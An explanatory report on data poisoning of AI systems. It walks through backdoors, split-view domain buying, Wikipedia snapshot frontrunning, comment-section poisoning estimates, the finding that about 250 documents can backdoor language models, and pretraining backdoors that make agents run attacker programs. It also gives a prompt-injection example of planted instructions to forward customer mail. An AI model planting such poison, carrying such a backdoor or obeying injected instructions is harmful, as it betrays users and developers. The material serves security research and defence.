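# Data poisoning of AI training pipelines and the risks of deploying models on unready data systems

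## What data poisoning is and how data reaches a model

Data poisoning means changing the data that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns from, or looks up when it answers, so that the model behaves differently. The term implies intent, so a mistake that has the same effect is called "accidental" data poisoning. Machine-learning programs learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so anyone who supplies the examples can influence that behaviour without breaking into the model or touching its code.

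Most research on data poisoning concerns two kinds of model. A classifier sorts inputs into categories, as a spam filter does with email. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, produces text. Data reaches a classifier in a few steps. People collect examples and label them, and then a training program fits the model to the labels. Data for a language model goes through more steps and involves more people.

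### From a web page to a running model

Developers start by collecting text, mostly from the public web, and they collect too much for people to read. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks on AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) may need 11 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anyone who can publish a web page, edit a wiki or post in a forum can put text where a crawler may collect it. People who compile the public datasets that developers download can also get text into the training data.

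Software then strips out the page code to leave plain text, removes duplicates and discards pages that look like junk. The engineers who write those rules can alter the data, and so can anyone with permission to change the stored files. Cleaning sometimes protects the data, but Hershkovitz (2026) warns in *Data Poisoning Primer*, written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, that removing duplicates and standardizing formats can also erase irregularities that would have revealed tampering.

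Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, comes next. The program repeatedly shows the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token, and adjusts the parameters to improve its prediction. No new data has to enter at this stage, but anyone who can alter the files the training run reads can still change what the model learns. Afterwards, the influence of any one document is spread across the parameters, so deleting the document from storage does not remove that influence from the model.

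A pretrained model can continue text but makes a poor assistant, so developers fine-tune it, training it further on smaller, chosen datasets to shape how it behaves. Staff or contractors write example answers for it to imitate. Other people then compare pairs of its answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Each contributor has more influence here than on the open web because the datasets are much smaller. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that developers often get this data from outside contractors and that an attacker could become one. They add that researchers know less about how feasible this is than about poisoning web data.

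Then the developer deploys the model, either by hosting it or by releasing its files for others to run. Vassilev and colleagues stress that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build applications on it. A bank that runs a customer assistant on someone else's model has usually seen none of the model's training data, and may fine-tune the model on its own data.

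Many deployed systems also search a retrieval store, a collection of documents such as a company's manuals and policies, and add the relevant passages to the model's input before it answers. Every employee who can edit the company wiki can alter this data, and so can a supplier whose manuals are copied into the store. If the system searches the live web, any site owner can too. An altered document can change the next answer without any retraining.

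Finally, any user can supply training data through what they type, their ratings and their corrections. Hershkovitz gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot whose behaviour users quickly changed in 2016 by talking to it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar risk in systems that detect cyberattacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on live readings because the normal signals drift over time. An attacker who imitates the readings of corrupted sensors during retraining can train the detector to miss a later attack.

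So an attacker could, in principle, poison data at any stage. But in April 2026, Hershkovitz still called such attacks on deployed language models "largely theoretical".

### Three aims, and a filter with 50 planted messages

In a hypothetical example, a company trains a spam filter on 10,000 messages, 50 of which were planted by an outsider. The filter scores each word by the share of training messages containing it that are spam, and uses that score as the chance that a new message with the word is spam. Among the other 9,950 messages, "invoice" appears in 100 legitimate messages and 10 spam messages, so its score would be 10/110, or about 9%. The 50 planted messages are obvious spam that also contain the word "invoice", and staff correctly label them as spam. This raises the score to 60/160, or 37.5%. The planted messages make up only 0.5% of the data but roughly quadruple the score, because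 the 9,840 messages without the word don't affect it.

If the attacker packs hundreds of everyday words into those 50 messages, the filter starts throwing away ordinary mail. This is general degradation, which the technical literature calls availability poisoning. It is the crudest of the three usual aims and the easiest to notice because, as Vassilev and colleagues observe, it lowers the standard accuracy figures.

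An attacker may instead use targeted poisoning to cause one specific wrong answer. The 50 messages could copy the vocabulary of a single supplier's quotations, so that the filter blocks that supplier and treats everyone else as before. The filter's overall accuracy barely changes.

The third aim is to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present. In the spam filter example, the attacker plants spam containing an odd phrase and gets it labelled as legitimate, so the filter learns to deliver messages with that phrase. A backdoor is harder to exploit than other poisoning because someone must plant the data and later also present the trigger to the finished model. Presenting the trigger is easy for a spammer, who can simply include the phrase in new messages. Controlling the labels is harder, and attackers who can't do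 it have to rely on clean-label poisoning, which typically takes more planted examples.

### Measuring the damage

The poison count in this example is 50 and the poison rate is 50/10,000, or 0.5%. If the company trains on 100,000 messages next year and the attacker again plants 50, the count stays the same and the rate falls to 0.05%. Much of the debate about how dangerous poisoning is concerns whether the count or the rate matters. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to poison language models of very different sizes, which suggests that the count matters. Published rates aren't always comparable, because some are percentages of documents and others are percentages of tokens.

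Three further measures describe how well a backdoor works. Each needs its own pile of test messages.

| Measure | Test on the invented filter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate: the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted | 200 spam messages with the trigger phrase; the filter delivers 184 | 92% |
| Clean accuracy: correct behaviour on inputs without the trigger | 1,000 ordinary messages; the filter sorts 970 correctly | 97% |
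| Near-trigger accuracy: correct behaviour on inputs with something similar to the trigger | 200 spam messages with a phrase that resembles it; the filter blocks 190 | 95% |

An unpoisoned filter also lets some spam through. If it would have delivered 6 of the same 200 messages, the poison explains most of the 92% attack success rate but not all of it. An attack success rate is hard to interpret without that comparison.

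Souly and colleagues use all three measures and note that the attacker wants them all to be high. The last matters because a backdoor that also responds to similar phrases will eventually be triggered by accident, which may lead someone to look for the cause. Some outcomes are hard to count as a yes or no. When the same researchers trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger, they measured perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

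### Prompt injection and theft

Poisoning is easy to confuse with prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into the text that a running model reads. The attacker may type the instructions in directly or, in indirect prompt injection, leave them in a web page or email that the model will process later. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, so a model can treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. Injection doesn't change the model's parameters, and its effect lasts as long as the text keeps reaching the model, whereas poisoned training data affects everyone who uses the model until someone repairs or replaces it.

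Sources differ on whether planting a document in a retrieval store counts as data poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks through documents that a model reads at runtime as indirect prompt injection, while Hershkovitz counts retrieval systems among the places where poisoning happens. A workable way to separate the two is by the content of the planted document. A page with a false refund policy poisons the store because it corrupts the facts the model uses to answer, while a page with instructions for the assistant to forward the customer's correspondence is an injection. Both attacks require the same write access, so the distinction matters less for protecting the store than for classifying the attack.

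Copying a customer database harms the customers but, unlike poisoning, doesn't change the model. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classifies attacks by direction. Poisoning goes from data to model. Other attacks go from model to data, by extracting training records from a model's answers, or from model to model, by copying a model through repeated queries. These categories can interact. The paper cites work in which poisoning made it easier to find out whether a given record had been in the training data.

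### Spam filters, digits and stop signs

The early demonstrations targeted Bayesian spam filters, which weigh word probabilities much as the invented filter does. John Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on one such filter at a conference at MIT in 2004. According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), one failed and the other worked but was impractical. Both aimed more at getting spam past the filter than at corrupting what it had learned.

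In *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) attacked a spam filter through its training data. They took a public collection of 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages and added about a hundred words to each spam message, drawn at random from the thousand most common in English. Precision, the share of flagged messages that really were spam, fell from 84.7% to 67.1%. The filter caught slightly more spam, but these percentages imply that it also rejected roughly 235 legitimate messages, up from about 87. With a better filter that ignored uninformative words, precision still fell from 94.5% to 84.5%.

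This was a generous test for the attacker, with poison in every spam message and so in about a sixth of the data. Stern and colleagues conceded that a real attack would need all the biggest spammers to cooperate, when each would gain by backing out. Four years later the required share looked much smaller. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a post to the mailing list of the SpamBayes filter, passed on the abstract of a study in which control of 1% of the training messages was enough to make that filter useless. Mason had not seen spammers try it. (Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that wrote signatures for computer worms, but the 2004 experiment fits their definition too.)

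Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, replaced random words with calculation. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes by the boundary with the widest gap on either side, and the examples nearest the boundary decide where it runs. The researchers trained one to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 7 and 1, from 100 images. They then copied an image of one digit, gave it the other's label, and altered its pixels in small steps, each in the direction that most increased the classifier's errors, recomputing the classifier every time. In symbols, they looked for the image x that makes

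L(x) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ fₓ(vₖ))

as large as possible. The vₖ are test images that the attacker holds, yₖ is the true label of each (+1 or −1), and fₓ is the classifier after training with x included; a term grows as the classifier gets its image more badly wrong. In the runs they show, a single planted image raised the error rate from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%.

That is a poison count of one. It is also a worst case, since the training set was tiny and the attacker knew all the training data, which Biggio and colleagues call a generally unrealistic assumption. Their point about access is more applicable today. They note that an attacker usually cannot reach an existing training database but can often supply new data to it, for instance by submitting malware samples to the collections used to train detectors.

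Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg then brought backdoors to image recognition in *BadNets* (2017). In their scenario, a customer pays a dishonest trainer for a model that reads traffic signs. The trainer adds copies of the training pictures with a small sticker on the sign and labels the stickered stop signs as speed limits. The resulting models misread more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. One of them also misread a real stop sign near the researchers' office, with 95% confidence, after they stuck a yellow Post-it note on it. In a related model trained to misread any stickered sign, they found groups of neurons that activated only when the sticker was present.

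With a yellow square as the sticker, the backdoored model averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean pictures, against 90.0% for a model without a backdoor, so a customer who checked the average would have accepted it. Another version, with a picture of a bomb as the sticker, was 76.3% accurate on clean speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the model without a backdoor. A customer who checked that type of sign separately might have questioned the result, but would have needed a model without a backdoor for comparison, and people outsource training because they do not have such a model.

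Good scores on clean inputs therefore do not show that a model is free of poisoning, so an organisation has to check the data as well. If it cannot list its datasets, it does not know what to inspect, and if it cannot lock them or compare them with earlier versions, it cannot rule out that someone changed them. Without a clean copy, it has nothing to compare the suspect data with or retrain from.

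## How poisoned pages get into web-scraped training data

Most research on data poisoning has assumed that the attacker can already change the training data, and has examined how much damage that would do. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could get poisoned data into a training set without breaking into a computer.

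### Buying expired domains

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses and captions, and users download the images from the original sites. Publishing a list avoids the storage costs and the copyright and privacy problems of distributing hundreds of millions of images. But the images at those addresses can change after the list is published. When an owner stops paying for a domain name, anyone can buy it and put a different image at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the list and the people who later download from it see different data. The attacker controls only the images, since the captions are part of the list.

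To find out how common this vulnerability was, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022 and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. Expired domains accounted for 0.71% of the 408 million images listed in LAION-400M and 1.51% of the 747 million in COYO-700M. Some of these domains were cheap and had many images, so an attacker who bought the domains with the most images per dollar could have controlled 0.01% of either dataset for $60, or about 41,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M.

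Older lists of image URLs had more expired domains, but new lists had some too. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000, because the list had taken nearly a year to compile and some domains had expired in the meantime.

An expired domain is useful to an attacker only if people still download the dataset. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each list and logged the requests they received, answering each with a "not found" error. To exclude ordinary web traffic, they counted a visitor only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains and at least half of its requests there were for that dataset. By this strict test, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

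They then tested the effect on a model, using their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten target words, such as "apple", they took 1,000 images with that word in the caption, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and replaced them with one unrelated picture. After training, the model labeled the unrelated picture with the target word in six of the ten cases. In a second test of the same size, they made the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flag nine out of ten harmless pictures as unsafe.

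The researchers found no sign that anyone had used the method. They searched for domains where both the owner and the images had changed since the dataset's release. They found one match in a dataset of 3.3 million images, and it belonged to a domain speculator showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but they inspected only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains that hosted at least one changed image, so they could have missed an attack. Six of the datasets now come with hashes that let downloaders detect a swapped image.

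### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. That protects readers better than it protects AI developers, who train on periodic snapshots because Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site. If a false edit is on the page when the snapshot program copies it, the edit stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer removes it a minute later. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for an attack that exploits this.

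The attacker has to know when the program will copy a particular article. In 2022, English Wikipedia started a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month, and each one took nearly a day. Several copying jobs ran in parallel, and each went through its own block of articles in numerical order at a steady speed. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs the site, published the starting time. So if a job reached an article five hours into the last snapshot, it would probably reach it about five hours into the next one:

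tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

Here t₀ is the time the snapshot starts, tᵢ is the time the program copies article i, and "prev" marks the same times in the previous snapshot. Wikipedia does not publish when it copied each article, but it does publish the time of every edit, so the researchers could work out the earlier copying times from which edits were in the snapshot and which were made just too late to be included. Most of their predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes.

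To poison a Wikipedia snapshot, an attacker must edit an article before it is copied, but late enough that volunteers don't undo the change first. In 18 months of edit records, about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who timed edits to best balance these two risks could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles.

The researchers knew each copying time only as a range, so they estimated cautiously, using the earliest possible time to decide whether an edit was too late and the latest possible time to calculate the chance that a volunteer had already undone it. However, the estimate favors the attacker by ignoring Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users, and the researchers doubt that anyone would reach such rates in practice. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with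 a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias were often more exposed because their snapshots finish sooner, which makes the timing easier to predict.

Wikimedia dropped its mid-month snapshot in January 2026, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker. Staff confirm in another Phabricator entry, *SQL metadata files problem*, that the remaining date for database files is the 1st. The Phabricator entry *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* describes how Wikimedia is also replacing its full-history exports with ones that read from a separate data store. The 2022 timings may not apply to the new exports. But the foundation has no plans to move the file of current articles off the old system, so although attackers may have fewer chances per year, each one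 may not be much harder to predict.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open dataset for training language models. Most of the rest comes from ordinary web pages, and many of those let visitors comment. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether text left in comment sections would still be there after crawling and filtering. Their attacker does not know which pages a developer will collect and cannot touch the developer's systems, so all they can estimate is a probability:

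P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The first term is the chance that a page accepts comments. The second is the chance that a comment on such a page remains after software converts the page to plain text. The third is the chance that the page then passes the filters.

For the first term, the researchers examined 181,857 pages from a recent crawl by Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most large training datasets. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages. For the second term, they edited saved copies of those pages, replacing real comments with planted questions and answers that averaged 37.5 words. They then extracted the text with Resiliparse, a program that strips out menus and page code, and 71.9% of the planted comments survived.

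The third term comes from Dolma 3's own filters. Simple rules about length, symbols and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages, a check for English let through 40.4% of those, and a program that scores writing quality let through 47.1% of what was left. Together that is 5.5%. The whole chain is then

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but its separate estimates multiply to 0.13%.)

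An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250/0.0013) to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data, the number that was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Nearly all of those attempts would fail because the page had no comment section, so the attacker would need to post only about 6,300 comments (250/(0.719 × 0.055)).

The wording of the comment seems to matter little. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues do not consider significantly different from 5.5%. They also had a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had survived, but survival did not improve significantly. This makes sense because the filters score whole pages, so whether a false claim in a comment gets through depends on the quality of the rest of the page.

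Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The comparison is loose because 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's share is of the finished dataset. To reach 0.13%, an attacker would also have to comment on every page that allowed comments.

### Moderation and stricter filters

The researchers posted comments only on their own test sites, to avoid harming real ones. For the simulation, they replaced existing comments in saved pages. Those comments had already passed any spam filter or moderator the site used, so the simulation counts every planted comment as published. In a real attack, filters and moderators would remove many of them. If only one comment in 20 stayed up, the attacker would have to post about 126,000 instead of 6,300. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that their count of usable pages may be too high because they could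 not see protections that run on a site's server.

Some comment sections also require an account. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, the researchers found that 84,429 (23%) accepted posts without one. An attacker limited to those would have to try about 820,000 pages to get 250 documents through, if the other rates stayed the same. The comment must also still be there when a crawler next visits, which the formula doesn't account for because it starts from pages that Common Crawl had already collected.

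Graf and colleagues tested only one pipeline, so their estimate of how many pages survive filtering could be too high or too low. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran raw web pages through three other public pipelines. DCLM kept 0.2% of them, FineWeb 8.7% and C4 15.3%. If pages with comments survived at those rates, the 190,000 attempts would rise to about 5 million with DCLM and fall to about 67,000 with C4.

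Text extraction adds more uncertainty. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) processed the same crawl with three extraction programs and then applied identical filters. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one program, 61% passed with only one. They recommend combining the programs because this yields up to 71% more text, but it would presumably let in more planted comments too. A developer could also exclude planted comments during extraction, since the extraction program Resiliparse has a setting for whether comment sections count as main content.

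The companies behind the best-known models may well filter more strictly than any of these public pipelines, but they do not publish enough detail for outsiders to check. Stricter filtering would not necessarily solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested DCLM on technical text that an anti-AI service had deliberately filled with errors. The filter removed 99.9% of that text, but also 99.8% of genuine technical documentation, because it was reacting to the format and could not detect the errors.

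Zhang and colleagues also looked in real crawls for pages from websites that feed machine-generated text to AI crawlers. They found 564 distinct documents from three of these sites in Common Crawl's archives for the first half of 2026. For one site, they also searched the finished FineWeb dataset. Two crawls from 2025 had captured 36 of that site's pages, and one of the 36 was in FineWeb. When they ran archived pages from the site through their own copy of the FineWeb pipeline, 3% survived, which would predict about one page in 36. Simulated filtering can therefore come close to real filtering, at least for pages the attacker owns, but this result is little help in estimating how many comments would get past a moderator.

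### Advertisements and rewritten text

Graf and colleagues found that advertising does not work as a way to get text into Common Crawl, even though an advertiser can pay an ad network to show the same message on thousands of sites. They examined more than a million ad slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because Common Crawl saves pages without running the code that fills the slots when someone opens the page in a browser.

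Some crawlers do run the code, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages again in a real browser. Most slots now filled, but 76% of them held the advertisement in a separate frame that text extraction cannot read. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it was either Google's suggested search topics or stray program code, and advertisers wrote none of it. The chance of capture in the formula is therefore close to zero, so the other two terms no longer matter.

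Developers sometimes have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, which protects against some kinds of poison but not others. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one company's product was better than another's remained in 65.3% of documents. Poison meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger remained in only 1.2%, and poison meant to make it repeat its instructions remained in 1.0%. For poison meant to unlock harmful answers, the harmful content remained in 70% of documents but the trigger in only 6.7%.

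A rewriting model preserves a passage's meaning but removes strings that look like errors, as triggers usually do. The 190,000 figure relies on the 250-document result, which came from backdoors, including the gibberish kind. If a developer rewrote every page and 1.2% of the poison survived, the attacker would have to try about 16 million pages instead of 190,000. For a plain false claim, the number would rise only to about 290,000. Developers who rewrite only part of their data leave any poison in the rest intact.

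### Effects on trained models

Planted text helps an attacker only if it influences the model. Graf and colleagues trained language models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text containing planted opinions about three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers favouring the first company, using 40 as poison and keeping 20 for testing. They then gave the model two versions of each test answer, differing only in which company they praised, and recorded how often it assigned a higher probability to the attacker's version. A model with no preference would score 50%.

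The poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on ordinary chat and safety examples with no poison in them. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to the score, compared with an unpoisoned model of the same size.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.001%, after | 0.1% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.1%, after |
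|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the highest dose shifted every model's score by about 20 points. The largest model's score rose from 52.5% to 71.5%. Fine-tuning then removed much of the shift, and more of it in the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the highest dose's effect, and the largest kept about 14%.

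Commercial models are far larger than 1.3 billion parameters, so if this trend continued, ordinary fine-tuning would remove most of this kind of bias from them. But five small models are not much to extrapolate from, and the results after fine-tuning look noisy. For example, in the 709-million-parameter model, the highest dose left a shift of 0.9 points, while a dose one-tenth the size left a shift of 2.7 points.

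The poison's format also mattered after fine-tuning. The figures in the table come from poison written as a chat with user and assistant labels, which a developer could easily filter out. Poison without these labels, which looks more like a normal comment, had almost the same effect before fine-tuning but essentially none afterward in the two largest models.

These doses are also much larger than 250 comments. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest one saw about 52 billion tokens, and even its lowest dose was 520,000 tokens of poison. At about 50 tokens per comment, that is more than 10,000 comments, and an attacker would have to post roughly 260,000 to get that many through every filter. Because the training data grew with model size, the largest model saw 20 times as much poison as the smallest at the same percentage, which may be why the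 lowest dose seemed to work better on larger models. The lowest dose in the smallest model was the closest to 250 comments, at about 520. It shifted the model's preference by 3 points before fine-tuning and 1.8 points after.

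## How much poisoned data it takes

Before October 2025, studies of pretraining poisoning usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues, for example, poisoned 0.1% of it in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). If success depends on the percentage, larger models should be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. Chinchilla-optimal training, a common rule of thumb, uses about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 600 million parameters then gets 12 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is about 7,100 documents of the length used in later experiments. A model with 13 billion parameters gets 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is about 155,000 documents.

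Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and their training data grew.

### 250 documents in 72 models

The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, making eight combinations of model and dataset size. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and they trained each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

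A poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure the backdoor's effect during pretraining. A backdoor that elicits harmful answers can be detected only after developers have trained the model to refuse, because a model that has only been pretrained will continue a harmful text even without a backdoor.

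With 250 or 500 documents, the attack worked at every size. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training, well above the 50 that counted as success. With 100 documents it failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the arithmetic is

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the data for the 600-million-parameter model. The share therefore fell by a factor of about 22 without making the poisoning less effective, and at its lowest it was about 600 times smaller than the 0.1% in earlier work.

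The models also learned the backdoor at similar points in training, and with 500 poisoned documents the curves for all sizes overlapped. Halfway through training, a small model and a large one have both seen half of the poisoned documents, but the large one has seen far more clean text. The large models mostly didn't lag behind, which suggests that the extra clean text did little to dilute the poison.

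Souly and colleagues tested no number of poisoned documents between 100 and 250, so the threshold for this attack could be anywhere in that range. They also didn't test shorter documents, and nobody has shown that 250 of the short web comments in Graf and colleagues' estimates would be enough. At about 50 tokens each, those comments would contain roughly 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 in these experiments.

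### A backdoor that switches languages

Producing gibberish is a crude behaviour, so Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save money, they used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and started from a published copy from halfway through its training. They continued the training with poison mixed in at rates from 0.1% to 5%. Again, attack success was similar across these rates after training on the same number of poisoned examples.

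The exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples in total when they made up a large part of a batch. A training program adjusts the model's parameters after each batch of examples, and the researchers suspect that the poison has to contribute to a certain number of separate adjustments, however many poisoned examples are behind each one. An attacker who scatters pages across the web would rarely have many in one batch, so this should make little practical difference.

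In another test, the researchers took copies of Pythia from about a quarter of the way through training, from halfway and from just before the end, and trained each on a few batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. All three had a strong backdoor after four batches, regardless of how much clean text they had already been trained on. But four batches of 1,024 examples contain about 4,100 poisoned examples. The number needed may stay nearly constant as the dataset grows, but the figure of 250 is specific to one attack and one way of delivering it.

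### Fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the result. They summarised the runs with a fitted formula,

success ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the poison count. Solving it for an 80% attack success rate gives about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit these runs too.

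They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters, had a larger effect than the size of the dataset. Reducing it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

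*SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make an AI agent secretly call a software tool, partly replicated this result. Its 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples. Success, meaning an attack success rate of at least 90%, depended on the number of poisoned examples and showed no steady trend with their share of the data. But no run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The threshold was more than eight times as high as for the language switch in GPT-3.5-turbo. The study was also a weaker test of dilution, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

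The share of poisoned examples still affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model also showed the behaviour without the trigger, which makes the backdoor easy to catch. In the fine-tuning attacks in *Phantom Transfer* (2026), the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number.

### What clean training removes

A backdoor can fade if training continues on clean data. Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned Pythia models for at least another 1,700 steps without poison, and the attack success rate slowly fell. The rate of decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they did not draw a general rule from only three mixtures. In one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, meaning that each further drop took longer than the last. Near-trigger accuracy, which the poison had lowered, recovered quickly. Poison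 that a model sees early may therefore leave a backdoor that is weaker but also harder to notice.

Fine-tuning on clean data had a stronger effect. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero.

The researchers then imitated safety training. In the language-switching runs, German answers stood in for harmful ones, so the researchers fine-tuned the models on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the attack success rate of the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo models to below 30%, and the same training brought Pythia's close to zero. But this training directly targeted the backdoor's behaviour. Refusal training would similarly target a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, but a developer is unlikely to have matching examples for a behaviour that nobody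 has thought of.

Earlier evidence was mixed. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), three of the four attacks that Zhang, Rando and colleagues tried with 0.1% poisoned data measurably survived fine-tuning. They produced gibberish, stole prompts or changed the model's stated beliefs. The fourth, which unlocked harmful answers, did not persist as strongly.

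### Planting a harmful command in pretraining

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not plant harmful behaviour in pretraining or show that a backdoor survives realistic safety training. Their largest model was also far smaller than leading commercial ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise argues that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model something as complex as stealing data.

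In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into agents that carry out a user's requests by typing commands on a computer. Poison in the pretraining data planted a backdoor that made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. The later training used clean data. It included training on example answers and safety preferences, as well as reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a program rewards successful attempts.

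The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could come up in ordinary work at that company. They gave each agent about 1,000 test prompts, tried each prompt 32 times, and counted a prompt as a success for the attacker if the agent issued the harmful command at least once. The table shows the results with 0.1% poison, after all the clean training.

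| Parameters | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A single attempt would succeed less often than these figures suggest. Hu and colleagues defend the generous count by arguing that a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

The wording of the poison made a large difference. These results come from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as a manual or a programmer's note might. When the poison imitated conversations between a user and an agent, the success rate for file paths in the largest model was only 3.2%. The researchers suggest that clean training overwrites a learned response pattern more easily than something the model has learned as fact. This makes defense harder for developers, because prose is harder to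 filter out than fake conversations.

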